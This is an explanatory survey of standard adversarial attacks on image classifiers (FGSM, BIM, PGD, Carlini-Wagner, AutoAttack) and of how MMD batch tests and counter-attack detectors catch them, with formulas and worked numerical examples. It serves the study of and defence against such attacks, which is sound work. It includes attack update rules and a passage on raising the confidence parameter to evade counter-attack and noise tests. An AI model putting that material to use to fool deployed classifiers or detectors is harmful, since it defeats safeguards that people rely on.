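# How well feature-based tests detect standard adversarial attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and AutoAttack

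## The five attacks and how detection is measured

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. In the standard case, a classifier that recognises a cat in a photograph may answer "dog" after a change too small for a person to see. Christian Szegedy and colleagues first described the effect in image classifiers in 2013. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) later showed that, on one large network, flipping only the lowest bit of each pixel value was enough to produce any chosen label.

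One defence is to train a network that resists such changes. Another is to leave the classifier as it is and flag altered inputs before anyone acts on its output. Feature-based tests do this using the classifier's internal activations, and researchers tend to try them on the same five attacks: FGSM, BIM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner (CW) and AutoAttack. *Maximum Mean Discrepancy Test is Aware of Adversarial Attacks* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2021) and *USAD* (Zhou, Tian and colleagues, 2026) both use all five. FGSM, BIM and PGD change an input as much as a fixed limit allows, while the original CW attack looks for the smallest change that causes an error, which might be expected to be the hardest to detect.

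### Measuring the size of a change

A classifier receives an image as a list of numbers. CIFAR-10, a common collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, has images of 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so each image is 3,072 numbers. Researchers usually scale these numbers to run from 0 to 1, which makes one brightness level 1/255. If x is the original image and x′ is the altered one, the perturbation is the difference δ = x′ − x.

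The two most important measures of a perturbation's size here are the ℓ∞ norm and the ℓ2 norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Under an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 8/255, an attacker may change every value at once by up to eight brightness levels.

If all n values in an image change by the full ℓ∞ budget ε, the ℓ2 norm of the change is √(n·ε²) = ε√n. For a CIFAR-10 image, √3,072 is about 55.4, so a budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 norm of up to 55.4 × 0.0314 ≈ 1.74, and a budget of 1/255 allows about 0.22. Converting from ℓ2 to ℓ∞ depends on how the change is spread. An ℓ2 norm of 0.5 amounts to 2.3 brightness levels if the change falls evenly on all 3,072 values, and to 128 levels if it falls on one. The factor √n also grows with the image. At 224 × 224 pixels, a usual size for ImageNet images,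 a budget of 1/255 already allows an ℓ2 norm of about 1.5, so ℓ2 figures from datasets with different image sizes are not directly comparable.

### FGSM, BIM and PGD

A classifier computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. Its loss L(x, y) on an image x with true label y is usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the classifier gives to y. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss, but an attacker who has a copy of the network can keep the weights fixed and adjust the image to raise it. The attacker can work out how to change the image from the gradient ∇ₓL, which has one entry per pixel value. An entry is positive if increasing that value would raise the loss and negative if decreasing it would.

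The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The sign function reduces each gradient entry to +1 or −1, whatever its magnitude. With ε = 8/255, a value whose entry is +0.003 goes up by eight levels and a neighbour whose entry is −0.9 goes down by eight. FGSM then clips the values to the range from 0 to 1. If the loss is a linear function of the image, this step increases it as much as the limit |δᵢ| ≤ ε allows, where δᵢ is the change to each value. The loss then rises by the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all values, where gᵢ is the gradient entry, and each term is largest when δᵢ has the sign of gᵢ and the full size ε. FGSM therefore changes each value by ε before clipping, which gives an ℓ2 size of nearly 1.74 on a CIFAR-10 image at ε = 8/255.

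Real networks are not linear, so a single long step often misses. Carlini and Wagner ran the targeted form of FGSM, which subtracts the step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for a chosen wrong label. On their CIFAR-10 network, it reached a randomly chosen label for only 51% of images, even though they tried many values of ε for each, while repeated small steps succeeded every time.

Those repeated steps are the basic iterative method (BIM) of Alexey Kurakin and colleagues. It starts from x₀ = x and applies

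xₖ₊₁ = clip(xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

with a step α smaller than ε. The clip brings every value back to within ε of the original image and into the range from 0 to 1. Because BIM computes a fresh gradient after each step, it can follow the bends in the loss. A pixel value whose gradient keeps its sign travels to the edge of the budget and stays there; one whose gradient flips back and forth may end up anywhere in between. The ℓ2 size of a BIM perturbation is thus usually somewhat below the maximum.

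Projected gradient descent (PGD), in the form that Aleksander Madry and colleagues made standard, adds a random start:

x₀ = x + ζ, with ζ drawn at random from within the budget
xₖ₊₁ = P(xₖ + η · sign(∇ₓL(xₖ, y)))

Here η is the step size and P is projection, which moves an image to the nearest permitted one. Under an ℓ∞ budget, projection is the same clipping that BIM performs, so PGD differs from BIM only in its random start, which is optional in some accounts of PGD. Under an ℓ2 budget, the step follows the gradient scaled to a fixed length, and projection shrinks any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

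FGSM, BIM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, designed to maximize the loss L(x + δ, y) subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. They don't favor smaller perturbations within that budget or stop when the predicted label changes. If a twenty-step attack changes the label from cat to dog at the third step, the remaining seventeen steps continue to raise the loss, and the image usually ends up well inside the wrong class.

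### Carlini-Wagner

Carlini and Wagner turned the problem round: find the smallest δ for which the classifier answers with a chosen wrong label t. A computer cannot easily search under a condition of that kind, so they replaced it with a penalty. Their ℓ2 attack minimises

‖δ‖₂² + c · g(x + δ), where g(x′) = max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(x′) − Zₜ(x′), −κ )

and Zᵢ is the logit of class i. The inner difference is a margin. It is positive while some other class still beats the target and negative once the target leads.

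The confidence parameter κ sets how far the target class's logit must lead before the attack stops increasing the lead. Suppose the cat logit is 5.0 and the dog logit 4.2, with dog as the target. The penalty starts at 0.8, the gap between them, and the optimiser reduces it. Some steps later, cat is at 4.5 and dog at 4.6, so dog leads by 0.1. With κ = 0, the penalty has now reached its minimum of zero, and the optimiser only shrinks the perturbation. With κ = 5, the penalty keeps falling until dog leads by five. An image made with κ = 0 lies just past the decision boundary, and *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out that a slight further change may return it to its original label. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 for their main results and proposed high-confidence examples for fooling a second network that the attacker had not optimised against.

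If the weight c is too small, the optimiser barely changes the image and the attack fails. If c is too large, the optimisation gives too little weight to keeping the change small, and the perturbation ends up larger than necessary. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Carlini and Wagner's attack rarely succeeded with c below 0.1. Above 1 it always succeeded, but the perturbation grew with c. Carlini and Wagner searched for the smallest c that works, using 20 rounds of binary search with up to 10,000 optimisation steps in each. To keep pixel values valid, they wrote each one as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies between 0 and 1, and optimised over w.

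The resulting perturbations are small. On Carlini and Wagner's CIFAR-10 network, their mean ℓ2 size was 0.33 for a random target label and 0.17 for the nearest wrong label. The second mean counts the roughly one-fifth of images that the network already misclassified as zero, so the mean for the rest must be nearer 0.21. An 8/255 budget allows an ℓ2 size of 1.74, which is five to eight times as large as these perturbations. Spread evenly, a perturbation of 0.21 changes each pixel value by about one brightness level. Image files store only whole levels, so rounding when the image is saved can undo the attack. Carlini and Wagner rounded every image before counting a success, and repaired the failures one pixel value at a time.

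CW in this form is a minimum-norm attack. So is DeepFool, which treats the network as if flat surfaces separated its classes, steps towards the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. Its mean ℓ2 size on the same network was 0.85. Whether an attack is minimum-norm or fixed-budget also depends on how people use it. Carlini and Wagner made FGSM into something close to a minimum-norm attack by searching for the smallest ε that worked on each image. Detection researchers often do the reverse. Gao and colleagues list CW among the ways to solve the fixed-budget problem, and both they and Zhou and colleagues report CW results at stated values of ε, a parameter the original attack does not have. One way to build such a version is to run PGD with the CW margin in place of the cross-entropy, as Croce and Hein (2020) did for some comparisons in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness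 with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. This kind of attack keeps the perturbation within ε but does not minimise it, so results labelled "CW" in two papers can come from perturbations of very different sizes.

### AutoAttack

AutoAttack is a package of four attacks. Croce and Hein built it because many published defences had looked strong only against a badly tuned PGD. It has no settings for the user to tune beyond the norm and the budget. Croce and Hein (2020), in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their code, list the parts of the standard version and state that they run one after another:

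1. APGD-CE is PGD on the cross-entropy loss with an automatic step size. The step starts at 2ε and halves whenever progress stalls, and the search then resumes from the best point so far.
2. Targeted APGD-DLR uses the same search with another loss, which divides the margin between the true and the target logit by a gap among the top logits. Multiplying all logits by a constant then changes nothing. Under cross-entropy, a network with very large logits can produce gradients that the computer rounds to zero. The attack tries nine target labels.
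3. Targeted FAB is a minimum-norm attack, again with nine targets.
4. Square Attack uses no gradients. It changes square patches at random and keeps the changes that help, for up to 5,000 queries.

Before August 2020 the second and third parts were untargeted, and some later papers still describe them that way.

AutoAttack's standard evaluation runs its four attacks in sequence. It first sets aside every image that the classifier gets wrong without any attack, then runs APGD-CE on the rest. It stores the images that APGD-CE breaks and passes only the remaining ones to the second attack, and so on. Croce and Hein wanted to know how many images withstand all four attacks, and that number is the same whether or not a broken image goes through the later attacks. But when the stored images are used to test a detector, the order matters because it determines which attack produced each image, and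 the four attacks don't contribute equally.

AutoAttack's successes can come almost entirely from one of its four parts. Croce and Hein measured each part separately on dozens of defended networks. On one network, the first part, APGD-CE, cut accuracy from 93.44% to 0.18% at ε = 0.02. On the network that Madry and colleagues had trained to resist PGD, APGD-CE cut accuracy from 87.14% to 44.75%, and all four parts together cut it to 44.04%, so APGD-CE accounts for 98% of the successes. On a network whose unusual loss function defeats cross-entropy attacks, however, APGD-CE only lowered accuracy from 93.52% to 89.48%. The second part, targeted APGD-DLR, lowered it to zero and would supply about 96% of the sample.

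Their tables contain no ordinary undefended network, which is what most detection studies attack. Plain gradient attacks almost always succeed against such networks. For example, the ordinary adversarial examples that Gao and colleagues made for a standard ResNet-18, a common image classifier, fooled it every time. At the usual budgets, an AutoAttack batch on an undefended network should therefore consist almost wholly of output from APGD-CE, a well-tuned form of PGD, with hardly any from FAB, the minimum-norm attack. At a budget as small as 1/255, more images may survive APGD-CE, and the other attacks may contribute more. A researcher who wants all four attacks represented can use the code's option to run each of them on the full set.

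A second problem is that AutoAttack's standard evaluation returns every image, including unaltered copies of those the classifier misclassified from the start and those on which all four attacks failed. Unless the researcher removes these, a batch labeled "AutoAttack" contains some clean images.

### Features, batch tests and single-input detectors

All five attacks target the classifier's output without accounting for a detector, which may find traces of them inside the network. A network processes an image in layers, and each layer produces a list of numbers called activations. Classifier features are the activations of a hidden layer, usually the last one before the output, which has 512 numbers in a ResNet-18. Gao and colleagues call them semantic features because images of the same class are close together in these features but not in raw pixels.

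A single-input detector computes a score from the features of one image, such as their distance to the nearest clean training images, and flags the image as adversarial if the score exceeds a threshold. A batch test compares the features of a group of incoming images, for example 50, with those of a clean reference set and checks whether both could come from the same distribution. The usual measure of difference is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a distance that compares average similarities within and between the two groups. The test gives one result for the whole batch and does not identify which images are adversarial. A batch may contain both clean and adversarial images, and the contamination share η is the fraction that is adversarial.

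The distance between two finite samples is practically never zero, even when both are clean, so a batch test needs to know how large a distance chance alone can produce. The permutation test finds out by shuffling:

1. Compute the distance between the reference set and the batch.
2. Pool all the images, deal them at random into two new groups of the old sizes, and compute the distance again.
3. Repeat this many times and sort the results.
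4. Raise the alarm if the original distance exceeds 95% of the shuffled ones.

If the batch is clean, the original division behaves like any other random division, so it ranks in the top 5% about one time in twenty. That fraction is the false-alarm rate α.

A small example shows how the test works and why small batches are a problem. Suppose three reference images have scores of 1, 2 and 3, and three incoming images have scores of 7, 8 and 9. The groups are completely separated, but six images can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, and two of these, the actual split and its mirror image, give the largest absolute difference in means. Chance would produce a difference this large 10% of the time, so the test cannot raise an alarm at α = 5%. With four images on each side, there are 70 splits and the probability falls to 2.9%, so the test can raise an alarm.

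The guarantee depends on shuffling, which is fair only if the images are independent of one another. Gao and colleagues point out that an attacker may break this independence, for example by making four adversarial versions of one photograph. They replaced the shuffle with the wild bootstrap, which allows for dependence by multiplying the terms of the distance by correlated random weights. A batch test also reacts to any difference in distribution that its measure can detect, so a harmless change in the incoming images can trigger it too, as Zhou and colleagues note.

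### Test power, AUROC and detection at a fixed false-alarm rate

For batch tests, researchers report test power, the share of adversarial batches that the test flags at a given α, usually 5%. Zhou and colleagues average it over 1,000 repetitions. Single-input detectors have two common scores. The detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate is the share of adversarial images that score above a threshold that only, for example, 5% of clean images exceed. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) does not depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a random adversarial image scores higher than a random clean one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

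All three run up to 1, and it is tempting to read them side by side. Suppose a detector's scores on clean images follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and its scores on adversarial images follow the same curve shifted up by 0.5. Let the batch test simply average the scores of the images in a fully adversarial batch and compare the average with the known clean mean. The same weak signal then produces all of these numbers:

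| Score | Value |
|---|---|
| AUROC, one image at a time | 0.64 |
| Detection rate at 5% false alarms, one image at a time | 0.13 |
| Test power at α = 5%, batches of 10 | 0.47 |
| Test power at α = 5%, batches of 50 | 0.97 |

In this example, the same scores give an AUROC of only 0.64 on single images but a power of 0.97 on sets of fifty, because averaging cancels the noise and leaves the shift. A power of 0.97 against one attack in one paper is therefore not evidence of better detection than an AUROC of 0.90 against another attack in another paper.

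AUROC does not determine the detection rate either. If a detector scores half of the adversarial images above every clean image and cannot distinguish the other half from clean ones, its AUROC is 0.75, and it catches 52.5% of the attacks at a 5% false-alarm rate. A detector whose adversarial scores are all shifted up by about 0.95 standard deviations has the same AUROC but catches about 24% at the same false-alarm rate. This difference matters particularly for CW, because some images may need a much larger perturbation than others to cross the decision boundary.

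The meaning of a 5% false alarm rate depends on whether a detector tests batches or single inputs. A test on batches of 50 raises one false alarm in every twenty clean batches, or one per thousand clean images. A single-input detector with the same nominal rate raises about fifty false alarms on those thousand images, and if its errors are independent, 92% of clean batches of 50 will contain at least one.

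## Why smaller perturbations can weaken a test, and when they do not

The original Carlini-Wagner attack makes much smaller changes than PGD at a budget of 8/255, which can make it harder to detect. A small perturbation limits how far the classifier features can move, and a batch test that looks for moved features needs more images when they move less. But small perturbations can still move features far, because networks amplify them. An attack that stops as soon as the label changes also leaves its images unusually close to the decision boundary, which other tests can detect.

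### MMD and the power of a test

MMD starts from a kernel, a function k(a, b) that scores how similar two feature vectors are. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²)

It equals 1 when a and b coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The bandwidth σ sets the scale: at a distance of σ the similarity is 0.61, and at 3σ it is 0.01. If clean images have the distribution P and incoming images the distribution Q, then

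MMD²(P, Q) = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

where x and x′ are independent draws from P, y and y′ are independent draws from Q, and E is the average. If P and Q are the same, all three averages are equal and the result is zero. With a Gaussian kernel it is zero only then. There is also a geometric reading, which the next derivation needs. The kernel turns every feature vector into a point in a larger space, and MMD is the distance between the average clean point and the average incoming point.

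With n images on each side, Gao and colleagues estimate MMD² by averaging

Hᵢⱼ = k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − k(xᵢ, yⱼ) − k(yᵢ, xⱼ)

over all pairs with i ≠ j. Leaving out i = j keeps the estimate right on average, since an image's similarity to itself is always 1.

They also proved that when P and Q differ and n is large, the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the true MMD², with a standard deviation of C·s/√n. Here s measures how much Hᵢⱼ depends on which images happen to be in the sample. C equals 1 if the images are independent and otherwise allows for dependence that fades along the sequence of images. The test raises the alarm when n times the estimate exceeds a threshold r, so

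power ≈ Φ( √n · MMD² / (C·s) − r / (√n · C·s) )

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For large n the first term dominates, which is why Gao and colleagues tune their kernel to maximise MMD²/s.

As MMD shrinks, s tends to shrink too, because when two distributions are nearly identical, Hᵢⱼ is close to zero on average, whichever images are drawn. If s is proportional to MMD, halving MMD halves the first term instead of cutting it to a quarter, and power depends on n and MMD only through the product √n · MMD. Take n = 50, MMD = 0.2, s = 0.2, r = 1 and C = 1. The two terms are 1.41 and 0.71, and the power is 76%. Halving both MMD and s swaps the terms, and the power drops to 24%. Increasing n to 200 images on each side brings it back to 76%.

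### How a small perturbation limits MMD

Write φ(x) for the features of image x, and suppose the network moves them by at most Λ times the ℓ2 size of any change to the image. Mathematicians call Λ a Lipschitz constant. In the kernel's larger space, the squared distance between two feature vectors a and b is

k(a, a) + k(b, b) − 2k(a, b) = 2 − 2·exp(−‖a − b‖² / 2σ²) ≤ ‖a − b‖² / σ²

because 1 − e⁻ᵗ is never more than t. Now pair each clean image with its own adversarial version. The distance between two averages cannot exceed the average distance between the paired points, so

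MMD ≤ E‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖ / σ ≤ Λ · E‖δ‖₂ / σ

MMD is therefore at most the mean feature displacement divided by the bandwidth. SAMMD, the test by Gao and colleagues, also multiplies its feature kernel by a Gaussian kernel on the pixels, which adds a similar term to the bound for the pixel change. The derivation assumes that the photographs, before they are attacked, come from the same distribution as the reference set. This is not quite true in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because they kept only adversarial images whose originals the network had classified correctly.

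Suppose Λ = 20 and σ = 10. A CW perturbation with an ℓ2 size of 0.21 then gives an MMD of at most 0.42. A CIFAR-10 perturbation at 8/255 can have an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, which gives a bound of 3.5. This bound doesn't constrain the MMD, because a Gaussian-kernel MMD cannot exceed √2 anyway. At 1/255 the ℓ2 size is at most 0.22 and the bound is 0.44, almost the same as for CW. On this argument, CW may well be harder to detect than PGD at 8/255, but there is no reason to expect it to be harder to detect than PGD at 1/255.

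A smaller σ would raise the limit but not necessarily the test's power. If σ is far below the usual distance between two images, the kernel is close to zero for every pair of different images, clean or not, so the test can barely tell clean images from attacked ones. Its power depends on how far an attack moves the features relative to the distances between clean images.

How well a test detects an attack depends on when the attack stops as well as on the size of the perturbation. On an ordinary network, the steps that PGD takes after the label has changed usually push the features further towards the wrong class. The CW objective with κ = 0 does not reward this further push.

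### What a weaker signal costs in images

Zhou and colleagues give a rule for how many images a batch test needs. With n reference images and m incoming images, they define the effective sample size as N = nm/(n + m). A test with false-alarm rate α misses at most a share β of contaminated batches if

N · η² · Δ² ≳ log(1/α) + log(1/β)

where η is the contamination share and Δ is the difference that the test measures between clean and adversarial images. The sign ≳ means "at least, up to a constant" that depends on the kernel.

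They state the rule for two statistics of their own. Variance discrepancy (VD) compares how widely the features spread in the two groups. Perturbation-based covariance discrepancy (PCD) compares how the features respond to random noise. PCD is an MMD computed on covariance matrices instead of feature vectors, and the same reasoning applies to MMD on features. If a share η of the batch is adversarial, the batch average moves only η of the way from the clean average to the adversarial one, so MMD is η times what it would be for a fully adversarial batch.

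Set the unknown constant to 1, α to 5% and β to 10%. The right-hand side is then 3.0 + 2.3 = 5.3. With a reference set of 100 images:

| Difference Δ | Contamination share η | N needed | Incoming images needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1 | 14.7 | 18 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 58.9 | 144 |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 58.9 | 144 |
| 0.15 | 1 | 235 | impossible |

Halving the difference quadruples the required N but multiplies the number of incoming images needed by eight, because the size of the reference set also limits N. N stays below 100 however many incoming images the defender collects. In the last row, the defender needs more reference images. With 500 reference images, 446 incoming images would be enough.

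VD has a further complication because mixing clean and adversarial inputs itself changes the spread. Its Δ is |V(clean) − V(adversarial) − (1 − η)·MMD²|, where V is the spread of each group and MMD² compares the two groups. Suppose adversarial features are more tightly packed than clean ones, so that V(clean) − V(adversarial) = 0.1, and MMD² is 0.2. When half the batch is adversarial (η = 0.5), Δ is zero and VD cannot detect the adversarial inputs at any sample size.

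### Why small changes can still move the features far

The Lipschitz bound is only an upper limit on MMD. Adversarial examples exist because networks greatly amplify some small changes, and attacks search for those changes. A CIFAR-10 image with all values around 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of about 28. A CW perturbation of length 0.21 is less than 1% of that, but it still changes the network's prediction.

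That change of answer requires a minimum movement of the features, whatever happens to the pixels. In a typical classifier the last layer is linear, so the logit of class c is w_c · φ(x) + b_c, where w_c is a list of weights and b_c a constant. Let m be the lead of the true class y over a wrong class t. To remove this lead, the features must move by at least

m / ‖w_y − w_t‖

which is their distance from the boundary between the two classes. Suppose the lead is 8 and the weight vectors differ by 2 in length, meaning ‖w_y − w_t‖ = 2. Any successful attack towards t then moves the features by at least 4 units. With Λ = 20, a CW perturbation of 0.21 could move them by at most 4.2, so it has to use nearly all the amplification available.

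A PGD attack that continues until the wrong class leads by 12 must move the features by at least (8 + 12)/2 = 10 units. If both attacks take the shortest route through feature space, PGD moves the features 2.5 times as far as CW, although its pixel perturbation at 8/255 may be eight times as large. If MMD grows in proportion to the feature displacement, detecting CW requires about six times the effective sample size needed for PGD, rather than the almost seventy times estimated from pixel sizes alone.

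MMD doesn't always grow with the displacement, though. It compares whole distributions and doesn't follow individual images, so an attack that moves cats to where clean dogs lie, and dogs to where clean cats lie, could go unnoticed. Consider a single feature with half of the clean images at −1, half at +1, the class boundary at 0 and σ = 1:

| Where the attack leaves the images | Displacement | MMD |
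|---|---|---|
| On the boundary, at 0 | 1 | 0.60 |
| At the other class's clean position | 2 | 0 |
| Beyond it, at −3 and +3 | 4 | 0.97 |

In this example, the attack that stops early is easy to detect because it leaves every image in a gap where no clean image lies, while the attack that goes twice as far is undetectable. Real features have hundreds of dimensions, and an adversarial "dog" need not resemble a clean dog in all of them, so perfect cancellation is unlikely. But the example shows that a larger displacement does not guarantee a larger MMD. Whether PGD overshoots the clean clusters, and by how much, has to be measured and will differ between networks.

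### The trace left at the boundary

An image just past the boundary has a low margin, and random noise easily changes its label. For example, if the boundary is flat near the image, a clean image might lie 0.2 from it and a CW image 0.005 beyond it. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.05 to every pixel value would then flip the clean image's label about 3 times in 100,000 and the CW image's label 46% of the time. On a CIFAR-10 image this noise has an ℓ2 length of about 2.8, more than ten times that of the CW perturbation, but it rarely flips the clean label because nearly all of it runs parallel to the boundary. The label of a PGD image that ends 0.3 inside the wrong class would practically never flip. A noise test can therefore detect CW easily and miss PGD, even though the CW perturbation is smaller.

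PCD applies the same idea to features. For each image, Zhou and colleagues add random noise several times, compute the features each time and record their covariance matrix, which describes how much the features vary and in which directions. PCD then compares the batch's matrices with those of the reference set.

They checked that the statistic responds to the boundary on artificial two-dimensional points with a straight boundary. They first moved the incoming points closer to the boundary while keeping their spread fixed. As the distance fell from 0.20 to 0.10, 0.05 and 0.02, PCD rose from 0.0001 to 0.12, 1.07 and 1.64, while VD stayed at about 0.003. They then kept the distance fixed and widened the spread from 0.05 to 0.40. VD rose from 0.004 to 0.22, and PCD stayed at zero. The example was designed to separate the two effects, but PCD also tended to have higher power on real attacks when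 the images were nearer the boundary.

Zhou and colleagues argue that MMD is insensitive to such patterns because it mainly detects shifts in the average. In their data, adversarial batches had clearly higher feature variance than clean ones, yet the MMD values of the two groups largely overlapped. "Insensitive" is a little strong for MMD with a Gaussian kernel, which can detect any difference in distribution if the sample is large enough. With σ = 1, widening a standard normal distribution by 20% gives an MMD² of 0.0067, close to the 0.0077 from shifting it by 0.2 standard deviations. The problem is more likely sampling noise in small batches. VD requires only one estimate per group, whereas with MMD the change has to be found wherever it occurs in the distribution. Neither kind of MMD on ordinary features measures the effect of adding noise, which is the more direct sign of an image at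 the boundary.

### Detecting Carlini-Wagner with a second attack

One detector runs a CW attack on every incoming image and measures how large a perturbation is needed to move the image across the decision boundary. A clean image usually needs a larger perturbation than one that CW has already attacked, because the attacked image lies just past the boundary and a tiny step takes it back. The detector flags an image if the perturbation it measures is smaller than a threshold.

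Earlier researchers had tried such counter-attacks experimentally. Rottmann, Maag and colleagues (2020) proved in *Detection of Iterative Adversarial Attacks via Counter Attack* that the method must work for the ℓ2 version of CW under certain conditions. Their proof covers ReLU networks, whose hidden units keep positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the space of images into finitely many flat-sided regions, and its logits are linear functions of the image within each region.

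The proof has three steps:

1. A successful attack ends on the boundary. With κ = 0, CW's penalty is zero throughout the wrong class. Only the distance term is left there, and it pulls the image back towards the original, so the attack cannot settle inside the wrong class. If the step sizes shrink to zero slowly enough, a successful attack converges to a point x* on the boundary, though not necessarily the nearest one.
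2. A second attack stays close to that point. Suppose the first attack stops within a distance ρ of x*, and the second starts there and stops as soon as the label changes. The second attack then never goes further than 3ρ from x*. Between 2ρ and 3ρ every step brings it closer to x*, and the steps are too short to jump across this zone. It follows that the second perturbation is at most eight times as long as the distance that the first attack still had to go.
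3. The two groups separate. As the first attack runs for more iterations, it approaches x*, and the second perturbation shrinks to zero. A clean image almost never lies exactly on a boundary, so its distance stays positive. The AUROC tends to 1.

The second step requires the ball of radius 3ρ to lie inside the linear regions that meet at x*. Within each region, the penalty must have a non-zero gradient wherever it applies, and no border between regions may run along the decision boundary. The second attack also needs a small enough step size and a large enough penalty weight. Rottmann and colleagues expect the two conditions on the network to hold almost always after ordinary training. It is harder to check whether the first attack has come close enough to x*. The theorem doesn't give the number of iterations needed, so it guarantees nothing about an attack that stops after a thousand.

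Rottmann and colleagues therefore began with a case where they could check the conditions, a network with eight hidden units that classifies points in the plane into two crescent-shaped groups. With up to 2,048 iterations of the first attack, the test separated attacked points from clean ones perfectly. They could not check the conditions on CIFAR-10 but saw similar behaviour. All but five images returned to their original class under the second attack after 1,024 iterations.

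They then used the attack's default settings, with 1,000 iterations for each attack. For ℓ2 attacks, the AUROC was 0.991 on CIFAR-10 (5,000 clean and 5,000 attacked images) and 0.960 on ImageNet (500 of each). The second attack returned 99.94% of the attacked CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of the attacked ImageNet images to their original class. When the two attacks used different norms, the AUROC was between 0.892 and 0.997, so the defender need not know which norm the attacker minimised.

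In the first version of their paper, Rottmann, Peyron and colleagues (2020) also reported that, at the threshold with the highest accuracy on CIFAR-10, the ℓ2 detector caught 96.1% of attacked images and wrongly flagged 3.8% of clean ones. It did slightly better on attacks that aimed for a chosen label, with an AUROC of 0.994. Such attacks may need a longer first perturbation, but they still end at a boundary.

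These results show that the smallest perturbations are not always the hardest to detect. The better CW minimises its perturbation, the closer the image lies to the decision boundary and the easier it is to detect with a second attack. Saving the image in whole brightness levels should have little effect on this. If the boundary is flat and the rounding errors are independent, rounding moves a CIFAR-10 image only about 0.001 toward or away from the boundary, far less than a clean image's usual distance from it.

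The detector measures distances between images, so this evidence does not show whether MMD on features would find the same attacks. Checking an image also takes about as much computation as attacking it. The proof depends on CW stopping at the boundary and does not carry over to FGSM or PGD. Rottmann and colleagues note that earlier counter-attack detectors found strong attacks with small perturbations, such as CW, much more reliably than weaker ones. They do not claim that the detector would withstand an attacker who knows about it, and adjusting CW's confidence parameter is an obvious way to try to evade it.

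### What raising κ should do

With κ above zero, CW should settle where the target class leads by κ, some way inside the wrong class. Suppose that the lead changes by 40 for every unit of ℓ2 distance, so that a clean image with a lead of 8 lies 0.2 from the boundary. If the features again move by the shortest route:

| κ | Perturbation size | Distance past the boundary | Feature displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
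| 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 4 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 6 |
| 8 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 8 |

At κ = 8, the attacked image is as far from the boundary as the clean one was, so a counter-attack can no longer distinguish them by distance, and a noise test should fail for the same reason. But the perturbation and the feature displacement have both doubled, which should help an MMD-based test unless the features land among those of clean images from the other class. Raising κ to evade counter-attack and noise tests may therefore make the attack easier to detect with MMD.

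Rottmann and colleagues ran their experiments at κ = 0 and left higher values to future work, though they expected CW's efficiency to remain noticeable. That seems plausible for small κ, but the calculation above suggests that little of the signal would remain once κ approaches the usual lead on clean images.

### Predictions for the experiments

If the power of MMD tests is limited by how far an attack moves features, it should generally rise with ε for a given fixed-budget attack and fall towards the false-alarm rate as ε approaches zero. Larger batches should make up for a smaller ε, roughly in line with the sample-size rule. A clear drop in power at a large ε would instead suggest that the attack is moving features into regions occupied by clean images of other classes.

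Original CW with κ = 0 should be harder for an MMD test to detect than PGD at 8/255, on the same network and with the same batch size. The gap should be much smaller when PGD is run at 1/255, where the two attacks' perturbations have similar ℓ2 sizes. Results labelled "CW" at a stated ε may come from PGD with the CW margin loss. In that case, the images need not lie near the decision boundary, and the results should resemble those of ordinary PGD.

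The most informative comparison is between different statistics on the same images. If the boundary argument is right, CW should be hard to detect with tests of feature displacement and easy to detect with tests of margin or noise stability, and raising κ should gradually reverse this pattern. If minimum-norm attacks were instead harder to detect in general, CW would be the hardest attack to detect with every test.

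## The first batch tests, from pixels to classifier features

The first batch tests for adversarial inputs compared only raw inputs. On simple data they could flag some attacks from only ten inputs, but the approach later failed on CIFAR-10 photographs. Researchers then tried class probabilities and, by 2021, the hidden features of the attacked classifier. Zhou and colleagues note that most of these tests used the same statistic, MMD.

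### A kernel test on raw inputs

Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017), in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples*, argued that adversarial examples must have a different distribution from the training data, since otherwise the classifier would get them right. If a classifier errs on 1% of clean images and on every adversarial one, the set of images it misclassifies has a probability of 1% under the clean distribution and 100% under the adversarial one, so the two distributions are almost as different as possible. But a defender who doesn't know the true labels can't tell which images belong to that set. A practical test therefore needs a statistic that can be computed without labels and still detects the difference in a small batch.

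Grosse and colleagues tried MMD with a Gaussian kernel on three datasets. MNIST images have 28 × 28 pixels. DREBIN describes 129,013 Android apps, 5,560 of them malicious, by 545,333 binary features, which they reduced to 955. MicroRNA contains measurements of 3,966 blood serum samples, 1,280 of them from breast cancer cases, and Grosse and colleagues used five measurements from each sample.

The first batch tests covered FGSM and three other attacks. The Jacobian-based saliency map approach (JSMA) changes one feature at a time, choosing the one that helps most to reach a wrong class. An attack on linear support vector machines (SVMs), which separate classes with flat boundaries, pushes the input across the boundary, and its changes are much like those of FGSM. The attack on decision trees finds the nearest branch that ends in another class and changes the feature that leads there. On MNIST,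 JSMA changed about 20 pixels on average and the decision-tree attack changed about one.

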